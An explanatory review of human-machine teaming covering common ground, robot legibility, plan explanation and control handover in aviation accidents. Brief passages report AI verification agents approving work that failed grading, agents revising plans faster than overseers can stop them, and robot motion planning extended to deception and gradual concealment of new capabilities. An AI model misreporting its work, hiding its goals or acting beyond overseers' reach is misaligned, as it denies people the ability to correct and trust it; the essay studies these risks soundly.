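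The surgeons were removing a gallbladder through small incisions, guided by a camera inside the patient. The resident who operated was in his final year of training and had taken part in 80 to 90 such operations. The attending surgeon supervising him had taken part in at least 1,200. A medical student held the camera. To remove the gallbladder safely, they had to find, clip and cut the cystic artery, which supplies it with blood. Clipping the wrong vessel could seriously harm the patient.

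The student asked whether the artery was visible yet. The resident pointed to it with his instrument four times before the student said, "Okay yeah yeah", and twice more afterward. The attending surgeon, watching the same pictures, remarked that the vessel was "pretty big" and added, "That may be right". The resident took "right" to mean the right hepatic artery, which supplies the liver and which surgeons can mistake for the cystic artery. The two surgeons dealt with the gallbladder's duct, then resumed the search. They eventually found a much smaller vessel, which they agreed was the cystic artery, and the operation ended well. In trying to teach the student, the resident discovered that his supervisor doubted what he was pointing at.

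The first problem for the theory is that the student's "yeah" claimed understanding but did not demonstrate it. He may have been looking at a different strand of tissue, and nothing he said would have revealed this.

The 2001 paper finds a deeper problem in an earlier model by Clark and Catherine Marshall. In that model, people have especially strong grounds for mutual knowledge when they attend to the same object at the same time. If only the speaker is attending to it, the listener must at least be able to locate it. The student could see the screen clearly, but he needed some of a surgeon's training to pick out an artery among strands of tissue. The assumption that he could locate the artery is therefore almost as complicated as the shared understanding it is supposed to explain.

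The theory also does not explain well how understanding develops over time. A minute before the exchange, an observer might have said that the two surgeons had common ground about the artery, but a minute afterwards the same observer would have said that they had lacked it all along. The term describes each outcome without explaining how the surgeons reached it. Koschmann (2016) similarly objects in *The Trouble with Common Ground* that Clark's model does not adequately account for how meaning emerges for each participant from one step to the next. He suggests starting instead from the work of the sociologist Alfred Schütz, who held that one person's purpose in asking a question becomes the other's reason for answering it.

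The criticism is strongest when loss of common ground is offered as the cause of an accident. Saying that a crew crashed because it "lost common ground" adds nothing until someone specifies what each person saw, said and inferred. The fundamental breakdown is less open to this criticism because it consists of those details, which an investigator can check against a recording and interviews. Klein and colleagues, including Paul Feltovich, who also co-wrote the 2001 paper, had already taken that paper as a warning that people who look at the same scene may wrongly think they interpret it in the same way.

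The grounding criterion also remains useful. Koschmann and colleagues used it in 2001 to explain why the same words could be good enough for the student's lesson but not for deciding what to cut. For that decision, the surgeons relied not only on agreement but also on a rule the attending surgeon had given the resident, which was to clear away tissue until nothing else lay between the vessel and the edge of the liver. Koschmann and colleagues recount in the later paper that the surgeons returned to this rule after cutting the small vessel and confirmed that they could see no other candidate. Such a check tests a shared belief against the patient's anatomy, so it can expose an error even when everyone agrees, and it is equally useful when one of the parties is software.

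### Agents that change their plans

In their 2026 commentary, Lou and colleagues consider what happens to team situation awareness when people are trying to understand an AI agent that keeps changing, rather than something fixed, such as which vessel supplies a gallbladder. They distinguish three sources of uncertainty, which can be illustrated by a hypothetical evacuation in which a coordinator works with an agent that assigns ambulances to a flooded town.

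- *Trajectory.* The agent chooses and revises its steps as it works. The coordinator approves a plan at 2.00 that uses the northern road. At 2.10 the agent learns that the road has closed and sends the ambulances another way.
- *Outputs.* The agent writes fluent summaries whose basis is hard to judge. It reports that a bridge is open, but the information comes from a message sent that morning.
- *Governing rules.* The policy that the agent follows can change between sessions. The coordinator expects it to put hospital patients first, as it did yesterday, but an update has altered its priorities.

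The usual theory of team situation awareness holds that partners come to understand each other better as they compare expectations with events and correct their mistakes. Lou and colleagues argue that this works only if the task, the partner's behaviour and the goals are stable enough for the corrections to converge. They suggest that repeated updating with an agent of this kind may widen a disagreement. The coordinator in the flooded town, for example, might use the 2.00 plan to correct the 2.10 one. If the agent treated her correction as a new preference and planned around it, their disagreement would grow with each exchange.

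They also warn that shared awareness can exist alongside a loss of oversight. The coordinator might describe the current plan accurately at every briefing and still have no chance to stop a step before the agent takes it. The fundamental breakdown also becomes more likely, because every revision creates something she does not know she is supposed to know. She was well informed when she approved the plan at 2.00, but ten minutes later that plan had been replaced.

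Lou and colleagues offer these as arguments and research questions, and present no measurements. The failures in Khatua and colleagues' experiment are compatible with Lou and colleagues' concerns, but both partners in that experiment were machines and each had a fixed assignment. Lou and colleagues also propose measuring *projection congruence*, or how closely the partners' expectations of the future match, which would allow a more direct test. Researchers could interrupt an exercise at random moments, ask the coordinator what the agent will do next, and compare her answer with what it then does. If the usual theory holds for such agents, her predictions should improve during the exercise, but if Lou and colleagues are right, her predictions may get worse even as she and the agent exchange more information.

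## Robots that predict their partners and are predictable to them

Asking a coordinator what her AI agent will do next tests only whether she can predict the agent. The agent also has to predict her, and if it is a robot working beside her, a wrong prediction can put its arm where she is about to reach. Robotics researchers have expressed both kinds of prediction mathematically, so they can work out when a robot that is easy to predict in one sense becomes harder to predict in another.

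### Models of the partner

A conventional planning robot stores a model of where things are, what its actions change and what it is supposed to achieve. Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues (2017), in *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming*, argue that a teammate needs two more models. One describes its human partner, including what she knows, wants and can do, how busy she is, and what she will probably do next. The other describes the robot as she sees it, including what she expects from it. Both are estimates, because a robot cannot observe a person's beliefs.

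In one hypothetical scenario, two pairs, each made up of a person and a robot, are searching a damaged building. One person finds a casualty but does not know where to get a medical kit. Her robot has a kit but no time to deliver it, so it leaves the kit in the hallway she is about to use and tells her. Later both pairs hear of a third area to search, and each person assumes the other will take it. The robot has nearly finished its work, so it goes there and tells its partner.

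The robot then borrows equipment from the other pair without telling her, because she is busy. This spares her an interruption, but she no longer knows where the robot is, and she doesn't know that it has promised to return the equipment. She has no reason to ask, which is how the fundamental common ground breakdown begins. To decide whether to stay silent, the robot would need to estimate both how busy she is and what she will soon need to know.

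### Predictable and legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer would expect knowing the robot's goal, such as which object its arm is going to fetch. It is *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the movement.

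Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, set out the formulas in full. They assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently, and they represent inefficiency by a cost *C*, such as the length of the path. A path ξ then has the score

predictability(ξ) = exp(−C(ξ))

The cheapest path is the most predictable, and each extra unit of cost divides the score by about 2.7.

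For legibility, they model an observer who has watched the hand move from its start *S* to a point *Q*. The observer gives each possible goal *G* the probability

P(G | S→Q) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C(S→Q) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

where V_G(Q) is the cost of the cheapest path from *Q* to *G*, P(G) is the probability of *G* before the hand moved, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. A goal becomes less probable if the movement so far would be a detour on the way to it. The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal, *G\**, over the whole movement:

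legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | S→ξ(t)) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is larger early on, so a path scores badly if its goal becomes clear only at the end.

In an invented example, a red mug and a green mug stand 30 centimetres apart on a table. A robot hand starts 60 centimetres in front of the midpoint between them and has to fetch the green mug, on the right. Every 5 centimetres of path adds a penalty of one unit, and the observer initially thinks both mugs are equally likely targets. The straight path is 61.8 centimetres long. A bent path runs 25 centimetres diagonally to a point directly in front of the green mug, then 40 centimetres straight ahead.

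A quarter of the way along the straight path, the hand is 46.4 centimetres from the green mug and 48.8 from the red one. The hand started equally far from both, so only the difference between these distances remains in the formula. The probability of green is 1 / (1 + exp(−2.4/5)), or 62 per cent. A quarter of the way along the bent path, the distances are 47.3 and 53.1 centimetres, and the probability is 76 per cent. It is higher because the hand is much further from the red mug than on the straight path, but only slightly further from the green one.

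| | Straight path | Bent path |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 61.8 cm | 65 cm |
| Predictability, relative to the straight path | 1 | 0.53 |
| Probability of green after a quarter of the movement | 62% | 76% |
| After half | 79% | 91% |
| After three quarters | 95% | 97% |
| Legibility (these three moments weighted 3, 2 and 1) | 0.73 | 0.85 |

The better choice depends on what the person already knows. If she asked for the green mug, the bend gives her no new information and may puzzle her. If she is about to pick up a mug herself, the earlier clue from the bend could prevent a collision.

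Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction between legible and predictable movement online with 432 people, using videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot named HERB and a person. Some participants imagined how the character would reach an object and then rated how well the video matched. Others stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal. On a score combining speed and accuracy, the legible movements averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have given 2.5. Participants rated the predictable movements as closer to what they expected by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but not when the character was HERB. Both effects were small, with the choice of path explaining about 2 per cent of the variation in scores.

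Exaggeration also stops helping past a certain point. The legibility formula can give ever wider bends higher scores, but in a second experiment, with 297 usable responses, a moderately bent path was as legible as any wider one. In a follow-up, 90 people watched only the first half of a movement. Those who saw the widest bend were less confident than those who saw the moderate one, and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither object. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how inefficient a legible path may be.

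That limit does not guarantee safety. In one of their calculated examples, making the motion more legible pushed the path closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites earlier work in which legible motion increased people's trust, comfort and perceived safety. People may therefore feel safer beside an arm passing closer to a hazard, so the designer has to set a minimum clearance separately.

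In her doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) moved from videos to a physical task that people and a robot did together. Her results suggest that predictable and legible motion improved performance and made the collaboration more fluent. More recent methods learn legible motion from data. One of them, Legibility Diffuser, ignores how ambiguous the surroundings are and relies on hand-tuned settings, according to *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026). A robot using it might exaggerate its reach even for a mug that stands alone.

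### Expected plans and explained plans

People also form expectations about a robot's whole plan. In a test case from *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), a robot has to bring a medical kit to a human commander. It fetches one from across the hallway instead of the nearby one, which is too heavy for the commander. An observer who does not know this will think the robot has wasted time.

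Subbarao Kambhampati's research group has developed two remedies. In *explicable planning*, the robot chooses a plan close to the one the person expects, even if another would suit the task better. In *model reconciliation*, it keeps its own best plan and corrects the person's model until the plan looks best to her too. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the second remedy with Fetch, a mobile robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. A user who doesn't know this might skip the tucking as unnecessary. It is enough to tell her that the robot can move only with its arm tucked, without explaining that tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

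A minimally complete explanation is the smallest correction to a person's understanding that leaves no other plan looking better to them than the robot's. A later correction about something else may still make the robot's plan look like a poor choice again.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, combine the two remedies. Their planner chooses a plan π and an explanation *E* that minimise

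|E| + α × (C(π) − C*)

where |E| is the number of corrections, C(π) is what the plan costs the robot, C* is the cost of its best plan, and α sets how much extra cost counts against an extra correction. The chosen plan must look best to the person once she has heard the explanation.

Suppose a rescue robot must reach a casualty after a building collapse, and its commander has only the old floor plan. Rubble now fills the north corridor, a hole in a wall has opened a way through a storeroom, and two doors have jammed in a wing the robot does not need to enter.

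| Route | Time on the commander's floor plan | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| North corridor | 4 minutes | 14 minutes, including clearing rubble |
| South corridor | 7 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Storeroom | Impossible | 5 minutes |

The commander expects the robot to take the north corridor. If it does, it does not have to explain anything, but it arrives nine minutes later than it could have. The storeroom route is the fastest, but the robot must tell her about both the hole and the rubble, because if she hears only about the hole, she will still think the north corridor is a minute quicker. To take the south corridor, the robot only has to tell her about the rubble, since she will then think that route is best as long as she does not know about the hole. The robot does not have to mention the jammed doors in any of these cases.

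| α | North: 9α | South: 1 + 2α | Storeroom: 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2 | North |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 2 | South |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 2 | Storeroom |

With α at 0.1, the planner treats one correction as being as bad as ten minutes' delay, so the robot clears rubble while the casualty waits. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati suggest that a robot with a poor radio link in a collapsed building may choose the expected plan. That could be reasonable when the robot is surveying the building but disastrous when someone is bleeding, so people who understand the mission should set α.

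Another disadvantage of the south route is that the commander never learns about the hole, through which she might have sent a medic. The formula doesn't count this because, for simplicity, it models the person as an observer and leaves out her own actions. An interdependence analysis would also cover what she needs to know for her own decisions.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested these explanations on people in a mock search and rescue task, in a later study also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They first asked 22 people to play the robot and explain 12 plans by marking corrections on a teammate's faulty map. Most participants marked every difference. When the researchers asked for as little information as possible, most gave minimally complete explanations instead.

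Another 27 people played the commander and earned points for judging whether the robot's plan was the best available. They lost a few points if they requested an explanation, but those who did usually judged correctly. In this task, the robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction. The plans people expected needed no corrections but had a cost of 16, nearly three times that of the best plans.

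Even when the plan was already the best one on their own map, participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time. The scoring encouraged caution, but the researchers also note that people do not calculate optimal plans the way a computer does. So a robot may not be able to predict what someone expects, even if it has a perfect record of what she knows.

### Learning a partner by swapping roles

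Cross-training is an earlier way to improve the models that the person and the robot have of each other. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-robot cross-training*, adapted it from human teams, where it helps members build shared mental models. The person and the robot repeatedly swap roles while they learn a joint plan. Suppose the person places screws and the robot tightens them. When they swap, the order in which she tightens the screws gives the robot evidence of how she would like that job done. She sees where the robot would place the next screw and can plan for it.

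Nikolaidis and Shah compared cross-training with standard reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns from rewards. They found statistically significant improvements in team performance with cross-training, as well as differences in people's trust in the robot and in how well they thought it performed. The method needs time to rehearse and roles that both partners can perform, so it would suit a factory crew better than a rescue team that receives an unfamiliar robot on the day of an earthquake.

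### Partners that use language models

A robot that understands speech can ask about a person's intentions, but it needs time to work out what to say. *Gaze-supported Large Language Model Framework for Bi-directional Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) compared a robot driven by a language model with one that followed a script. The robot gave spoken instructions and pointed at objects. Perceived confidence averaged 5.6 with the language model and 4.4 with the script (p = .039), but no other rating differed significantly, including overall usability, so this could be a chance result. Some participants complained of inappropriate answers and long delays. One could not tell whether the robot had been slow to react, saying "maybe it was my fault".

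A robot can also act too soon. *Learning to Assist* (2026) studies vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, typically a short run at a time. If the robot goes too long before checking the scene again, it may carry on with a handover after its partner has changed her mind. The study therefore had people work with two versions of the robot that went different lengths of time between checks. The task combined handovers with steps in a fixed order, and participants rated workload, usability and fluency. These ratings help compare the versions but cannot show how often a false start would injure someone.

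The human study in *TeamBench* (2026) is closer to time-pressed work with language models, although the partners were software agents handling files rather than robots. It covered 40 sessions with 18 people: 17 in which one person worked with two agents, 12 in which a person worked alone, and 11 in which three people worked together. In the teams, different members had the specification and the files to be changed. Participants most often attributed failure to time pressure (17 of 32 responses), followed by information missing across roles (14).

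Agents assigned to verify work in the benchmark often approved results that failed the benchmark's grading, whereas human participants rarely named missed verification as the main cause of failure. A person in a hurry has good reason to welcome an agent's approval and little time to find out whether the agent checked the work.

### Errors in the models

Dragan and Srinivasa's results for HERB show how easily a robot's model of a person can be wrong. After the path meant to be predictable failed to match people's expectations, the researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach for the object. Each imagined a different movement. One thought HERB's large hand would knock over the other object, and another expected the robot to move one joint at a time. The formula needs one cost *C* per observer, so a robot would have to learn a different *C* for each of these five people.

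The planning work usually avoids this difficulty by assuming that the robot already has the person's model. In *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming*, Chakraborti and colleagues call acquiring such models perhaps the hardest problem in the field, because a robot can learn what someone expects of it only by interacting with her over time. In the rescue example, suppose that a firefighter has already radioed the commander about the rubble. If the robot goes north to match an expectation the commander no longer has, its plan is slow and confuses her. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes Sreedharan's safer approach, in which the robot gives an explanation that works for every model the person might plausibly have. The drawback is that she may have to listen to things she already knows.

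A person's model of the robot also changes as she watches it. In an example from *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021), a robot retrieves valuables from a burning building. Its supervisor expects it to take the shortest route, but when it collects an unexpected item first, she infers that it is avoiding the corridor near the fire. A later detour then makes sense to her without explanation. A planner that treated her expectations as fixed might have rejected the detour. But relying on her to draw the right conclusion would be risky, since she could also have decided that the robot was lost.

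If a robot can predict what people will infer from its behaviour, its designers can use that ability to influence those people. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati suggest that a robot with a major software update might reveal its new manoeuvres gradually to avoid alarming its user, who would meanwhile have an outdated idea of what it could do. Dragan's thesis extends the mathematics of legibility to deception, since a robot can use it to calculate which movements hide its goal as well as which reveal it. In safety-critical work, people need a way to look up the robot's actual goal and capabilities instead of inferring them from its behaviour.

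### Time pressure and the field

The formula that balances plans against explanations includes the number of corrections but not how hard they are for the listener to absorb, as its authors acknowledge. A commander will find a correction much harder to absorb while she is directing an evacuation than during a lull. *Help or Hindrance* (2025) investigates this kind of problem with a robot that uses speech and lights to remind a team of tasks and help it find supplies in time-sensitive work. A robot can also signal its goal through motion. The bend towards the green mug adds about 3 centimetres to the hand's path, which may take less time than saying which mug the robot will fetch. But motion can convey a goal only to someone who is looking at the robot, and it cannot explain that a wall has collapsed.

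Most of the measurements supporting these methods come from videos, maps on a screen and short prepared tasks. The observer in Dragan and Srinivasa's formula chooses from a known list of goals, which is realistic when there are two mugs on a table. In a damaged building, a robot might stop because it has found a casualty, lost its radio link or run low on power, and the commander may have considered only one of these reasons. The experiments scored people on guesses, ratings and game points, and no participant had to decide whether to send a colleague into a damaged building based on what the robot seemed to be doing.

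## Overriding the machine and handing over control

A commander who sees a robot heading down the wrong corridor needs to be able to stop it in time. A stop button may not be enough, because she must first notice the problem, understand it and choose what the robot should do instead. Five terms help to describe what can go wrong:

- *Authority* is the power to take a decision or carry out an action.
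- *Responsibility* means having to answer for the outcome.
- An *override* is an action by which a person cancels or replaces what a machine is doing.
- A *mode* is an operating state in which a machine has particular behaviours, goals and priorities. The same control can have different effects in different modes.
- A *handover* is the transfer of control or responsibility for a task from one partner to another.

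### Responsibility without usable control

*Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a NASA paper by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues on electric aircraft that take off vertically, describes an authority-responsibility mismatch, in which one party is allowed to perform an activity but another must answer for the result. The responsible party then has the extra task of monitoring the work. These electric aircraft can be hard to control as they slow down and shift from wing lift to vertical lift, so engineers have proposed an automatic hover mode. If the software engages this mode by itself below a certain speed, the pilot has less flying to do but must watch the displays more often.

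US certification rules require designers to enable the crew "to intervene in a manner appropriate to the task". To do so, the crew needs enough time as well as a working switch. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, warn that people who are overloaded with other tasks will still be held responsible for automated actions they could not have controlled.

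A time budget can show whether a person has enough time to use the control they are given. In an invented example, one person on the ground supervises several uncrewed cargo helicopters. One helicopter detects a mast that is missing from its map and alerts the supervisor 20 seconds before it would hit the mast.

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Noticing the alert | 3 |
| Reorienting: finding out which helicopter it concerns, where it is going and what is in the way | 8 |
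| Deciding whether to climb or turn | 4 |
| Acting: selecting the helicopter and sending the command | 3 |
| The helicopter's response | 4 |
| Total | 22 |

If a supervisor sends the right command two seconds too late, the helicopter still hits the mast, even though an investigator who tested the override afterwards would find that it worked.

Reorienting takes the longest, so shortening it is the best way to make up the missing time. If the alert opened a picture showing the mast and the helicopter's projected path, reorienting might take 5 seconds instead of 8, and the total would fall to 19.

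That still isn't safe, because 5 seconds is only an average. Suppose she reorients in 4 seconds on eight occasions out of ten and needs 9 seconds on the other two. Her total would be 18 seconds when she is fast and 23 when she is slow, so she would miss the 20-second limit one time in five. The designer therefore has to plan for slow responses. One way is to make the helicopter slow down as soon as it sends the alert. If this stretched the 20 seconds to 30, even her slow responses would leave 7 seconds to spare. An airliner cannot slow to a hover, so its designers have fewer ways to gain time.

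### Out of the loop on Air France 447

People who have lost track of what the automation is doing are slow to reorient. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. The National Academies committee gives three kinds of cause: people monitor poorly or trust the machine too much, the machine gives them too little feedback, and people become less engaged as the machine does more. Better displays address the lack of feedback, but they help only once the person is looking at them.

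Neogi and colleagues point out that the 1951 report behind Fitts's list called people poor *passive* monitors. Someone who has reasons to check and can act on what they find may still monitor well.

A second-by-second record exists of the handover that preceded the crash of Air France flight 447 on 1 June 2009. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. The times in the table come from *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigation agency.

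| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| At once | The pilot flying says "I have the controls" |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| About 31 seconds | The speed on the left display becomes valid again |
| 45 seconds | The other co-pilot starts calling the captain |
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning begins and lasts 54 seconds |
| About 97 seconds | The captain returns |
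| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recordings end as the aircraft hits the sea |

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot recovers by lowering the nose. The pilot at the controls mostly raised it instead. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed, stalled and fell.

A takeover time means little unless the researcher says which event marks the end of the takeover. In this case, a pilot took the controls almost instantly, but the crew never both understood the situation and had the aircraft steady. Similarly, a driver's hands may be back on the wheel long before the driver knows what is in the next lane.

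One flight cannot show how crews typically respond or how much they vary, but the BEA compared this crew with others. Designers expected crews to react to a stall warning within a few seconds, yet neither co-pilot ever mentioned the warning. Crews in earlier incidents had also taken such warnings for false alarms. The BEA's study of airspeed failures in cruise suggested that crews never applied the emergency manoeuvre for such failures, so this crew was not unusual in failing to apply it.

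The left speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds, the standby display for 54 and the right display for at most 61. If the crew had kept the nose and engine thrust steady, they would probably have had valid speeds again after about a minute. Instead, in less than a minute they had taken the aircraft outside the conditions in which it could fly normally.

### Mode confusion

In its normal mode, the A330's flight control software stops the pilot from stalling the aircraft. When the airspeed readings disagreed, the software switched to a mode called alternate law, which lacked this protection. The other co-pilot read out the change. The BEA thinks the pilot flying may not have understood it and may have still believed the aircraft could not stall. If so, a stall warning would have made no sense to him.

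A second mode change was harder to see. The flight director is a pair of bars on the main display that show the pilot how to steer. The bars disappeared when the readings failed and later came back by themselves, unlike the autopilot, which would have stayed off until someone switched it on. Before the failure, the bars had shown the pilots how to hold their cruising altitude. Just before the continuous stall warning began, they came back in a different mode, indicating a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. Only a label elsewhere on the display showed the new mode, and neither pilot read it out. The BEA considers it likely that the pilot flying tried to follow the bars, perhaps because he thought they would keep him level.

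The stall warning then became misleading too. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the software treated the readings of the wing's angle as invalid, and the warning stopped. Pushing the nose down, which was the right response, made the readings valid again and set off the warning. At least twice the pilot flying reacted by raising the nose, which stopped the warning, though by then it was probably too late to recover.

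These explanations vary in certainty. The flight recorder logged when the pilots moved the controls, and the BEA could reconstruct much of what the displays showed. The BEA had to infer what the pilots believed from their actions and a few remarks.

The design of the messages made the handover harder. The software's check for several blocked probes worked, but the crew saw only its consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of mode. No message stated that the airspeed readings had failed. Meanwhile, another alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. In the terms of the Basic Compact, the automation signalled that it was dropping out but not why.

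In 2023, a lower French court acquitted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the crash, but the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both in May 2026. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), the presiding judge said that the lower court had overlooked the "causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". Both companies have blamed pilot error and planned to appeal, as dpa-AFX's *French Court Rules Air France And Airbus Guilty In 2009 Plane Crash* (2026) reports.

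### Abrupt and gradual handover

The automation on Air France 447 handed the whole task back to the pilots at once, when their instruments were least reliable. A more gradual design might announce that the airspeed readings disagree, briefly hold the nose and thrust steady, and let the pilots work out the problem before they take the controls. This would help only if the software could hold the aircraft steady without knowing its speed.

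Gradual handover can also leave people unsure who is in control. The two co-pilots had this difficulty with each other. About a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the other co-pilot announced "controls to the left" and took over. The pilot flying took control back almost immediately, without a word. If two people can lose track of who is flying, a pilot who shares the controls with a machine for 30 seconds may too. At each step of the handover, the pilot must know which functions the machine still performs.

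People can also stay involved throughout the work, so that less changes when something fails. The National Academies committee reviews experiments in which periods of manual work interrupted automated tasks. These interruptions reduced workload, improved performance, helped operators retain their skills and kept them more engaged during the manual periods. The results support regular practice before a failure but do not show how a machine should return control during one.

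It may also matter who starts the change, because operators who choose when to take over can prepare for it. In 2022 the committee still wanted research on when control should change hands, who should initiate the change and how. Neogi and colleagues found little research that would let designers fully predict the effects of new roles for people and machines, particularly in unforeseen conditions. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend that people be able to increase or reduce their involvement at the pace the work demands, with cues for when to do so. They drew this advice from earlier literature and revised it after practitioners used it to evaluate designs, but they say it still needs testing in practice.

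The case for a gradual handover is therefore stronger for the hours before a failure than for the seconds after it. The best response in those seconds depends on the fault. Software that has lost one source of information but can still keep an aircraft steady may be worth leaving on for another half-minute. If the software is causing the danger, people need to stop it at once.

### Must the machine always defer to people?

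Jalaeian and colleagues propose that automation should always defer to people, because people are responsible for the outcome even while the machine is in control. Users must be able to take full control. They also need help resisting a machine's influence when it is wrong, as the flight director's bars were on Air France 447. Jalaeian and colleagues' main example is the Boeing 737 MAX. They write that its automation kept pushing the nose down despite the pilots' persistent efforts to override it, and that 346 people died in two crashes.

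The official findings are more complicated, because the pilots had a way to switch the automation off. The software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. It relied on one sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. When that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS repeatedly lowered the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally.

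Two switches in the cockpit cut off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser. On the evening before the first crash, another Lion Air crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. AirInsight reproduces the Indonesian accident investigators' finding that this crew eventually recognised the unwanted movement, used the switches and continued the flight, turning a wheel by hand to position the stabiliser. The next day, 29 October 2018, the aircraft crashed with a different crew, killing all 189 people on board. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, that crew did not follow the procedure that would have stopped the movement.

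The Daily Herald's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* summarises the investigators' conclusion that nobody had told the second crew how to respond quickly to a malfunction of the system. The crew also did not know what had happened the night before. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces a finding that the aircraft's log did not mention the earlier crew's continuous stick shaker, a stall warning that vibrates the control column, or the checklist they had used. This omission made the fault harder for the maintenance staff in Jakarta to deal with as well. The investigators also listed the accident crew's own handling of the aircraft, checklists and communication among the contributing factors.

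The Ethiopian Airlines crash on 10 March 2019 shows a different limit of the switches, which could stop the stabilizer from moving further but could not undo earlier movement. That crew did use them, but could not then turn the wheel by hand. They restored power to the motor, and MCAS lowered the nose again.

In *Safety board*, Koenig and Krisher report Boeing's argument that the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem swiftly and follow a longstanding procedure. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in both investigations, questioned the assumptions behind that view. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) deals with how crews respond to several alerts at once. Aerospace America quotes the report's conclusion that the combination of alerts "did not trigger the accident pilots to immediately perform" the correct procedure.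 The board recommended that tests cover all the alerts a failure could cause, which Boeing's original tests had not done. It said it was examining the design assumptions, not judging the pilots.

Indonesia's investigators found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were wrong even though they followed current industry guidelines. A manufacturer could therefore comply with the guidelines and still leave a crew with an override that they would not find in time. The two accidents support the rule that machines should defer to people, but they also show that a switch is not enough unless pilots can recognise that they need it, amid the noise and confusion the fault creates, and can still fly the aircraft after using it.

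The automatic ground collision avoidance system in US fighter aircraft is the best-known case against making the machine wait for the pilot. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 deaths to flying an aircraft into the ground while it was still under control, and estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, credits the system in *Auto GCAS* with saving 13 pilots in 12 incidents, and explains that sharp turns can make pilots faint or lose their sense of which way is up, and that combat can overload them. Popular Science describes two pilots who lost consciousness over Nevada about six months apart and survived because the software took control.

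Those two pilots could not have completed even the first step in the time budget, because they could not hear an alarm. They also could not make a decision for the machine to defer to. These figures come from the system's developers and count only successes. They would need to be weighed against any unnecessary recoveries and any crashes that complacency caused.

The system contradicts only part of Jalaeian and colleagues' rule. It shows that a machine need not always wait for permission, but its pilot override is consistent with the principle that people should be able to take control back. However, a conscious but disoriented pilot could use the override to cancel a correct recovery. Air & Space Forces Magazine recounts two fatal F-16 crashes in late 2014 in which the pilots had lost their bearings. Designers must weigh that risk against the risk that the software is wrong and the pilot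 is right.

MCAS and the collision avoidance system both moved an aircraft without asking the pilot. The differences between them suggest when each arrangement is defensible.

| Consideration | The person should have the final say beforehand | The machine may act first |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Even a slow response fits the time available | An alert person would be too late, or the person may be unconscious |
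| Information | The person may know something important that the machine cannot detect | The machine can measure the danger reliably, without depending on one sensor |
| Cost of acting wrongly | Severe or hard to reverse | Small compared with the accident it prevents |
| Extent of the action | Long, repeated or open-ended | One short manoeuvre, after which the person has control again |

The original MCAS met none of the conditions for acting first. Its action could repeat, a single faulty sensor could trigger it, and a mistaken activation could be fatal. The collision avoidance system comes much closer to meeting them. Air Combat Command states that the system should activate only when needed to prevent a collision with the ground, so on most flights it should never take control.

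Boeing's redesign brought MCAS closer to meeting the same conditions. Boeing stated that the software would now act only if both sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to a false reading, and would never move the stabiliser further than the pilot could counter with the control column. The last change matters most for the time available to respond. Pilots already pull back on the column when the nose drops, so they no longer have to work out which system has failed before overriding MCAS.

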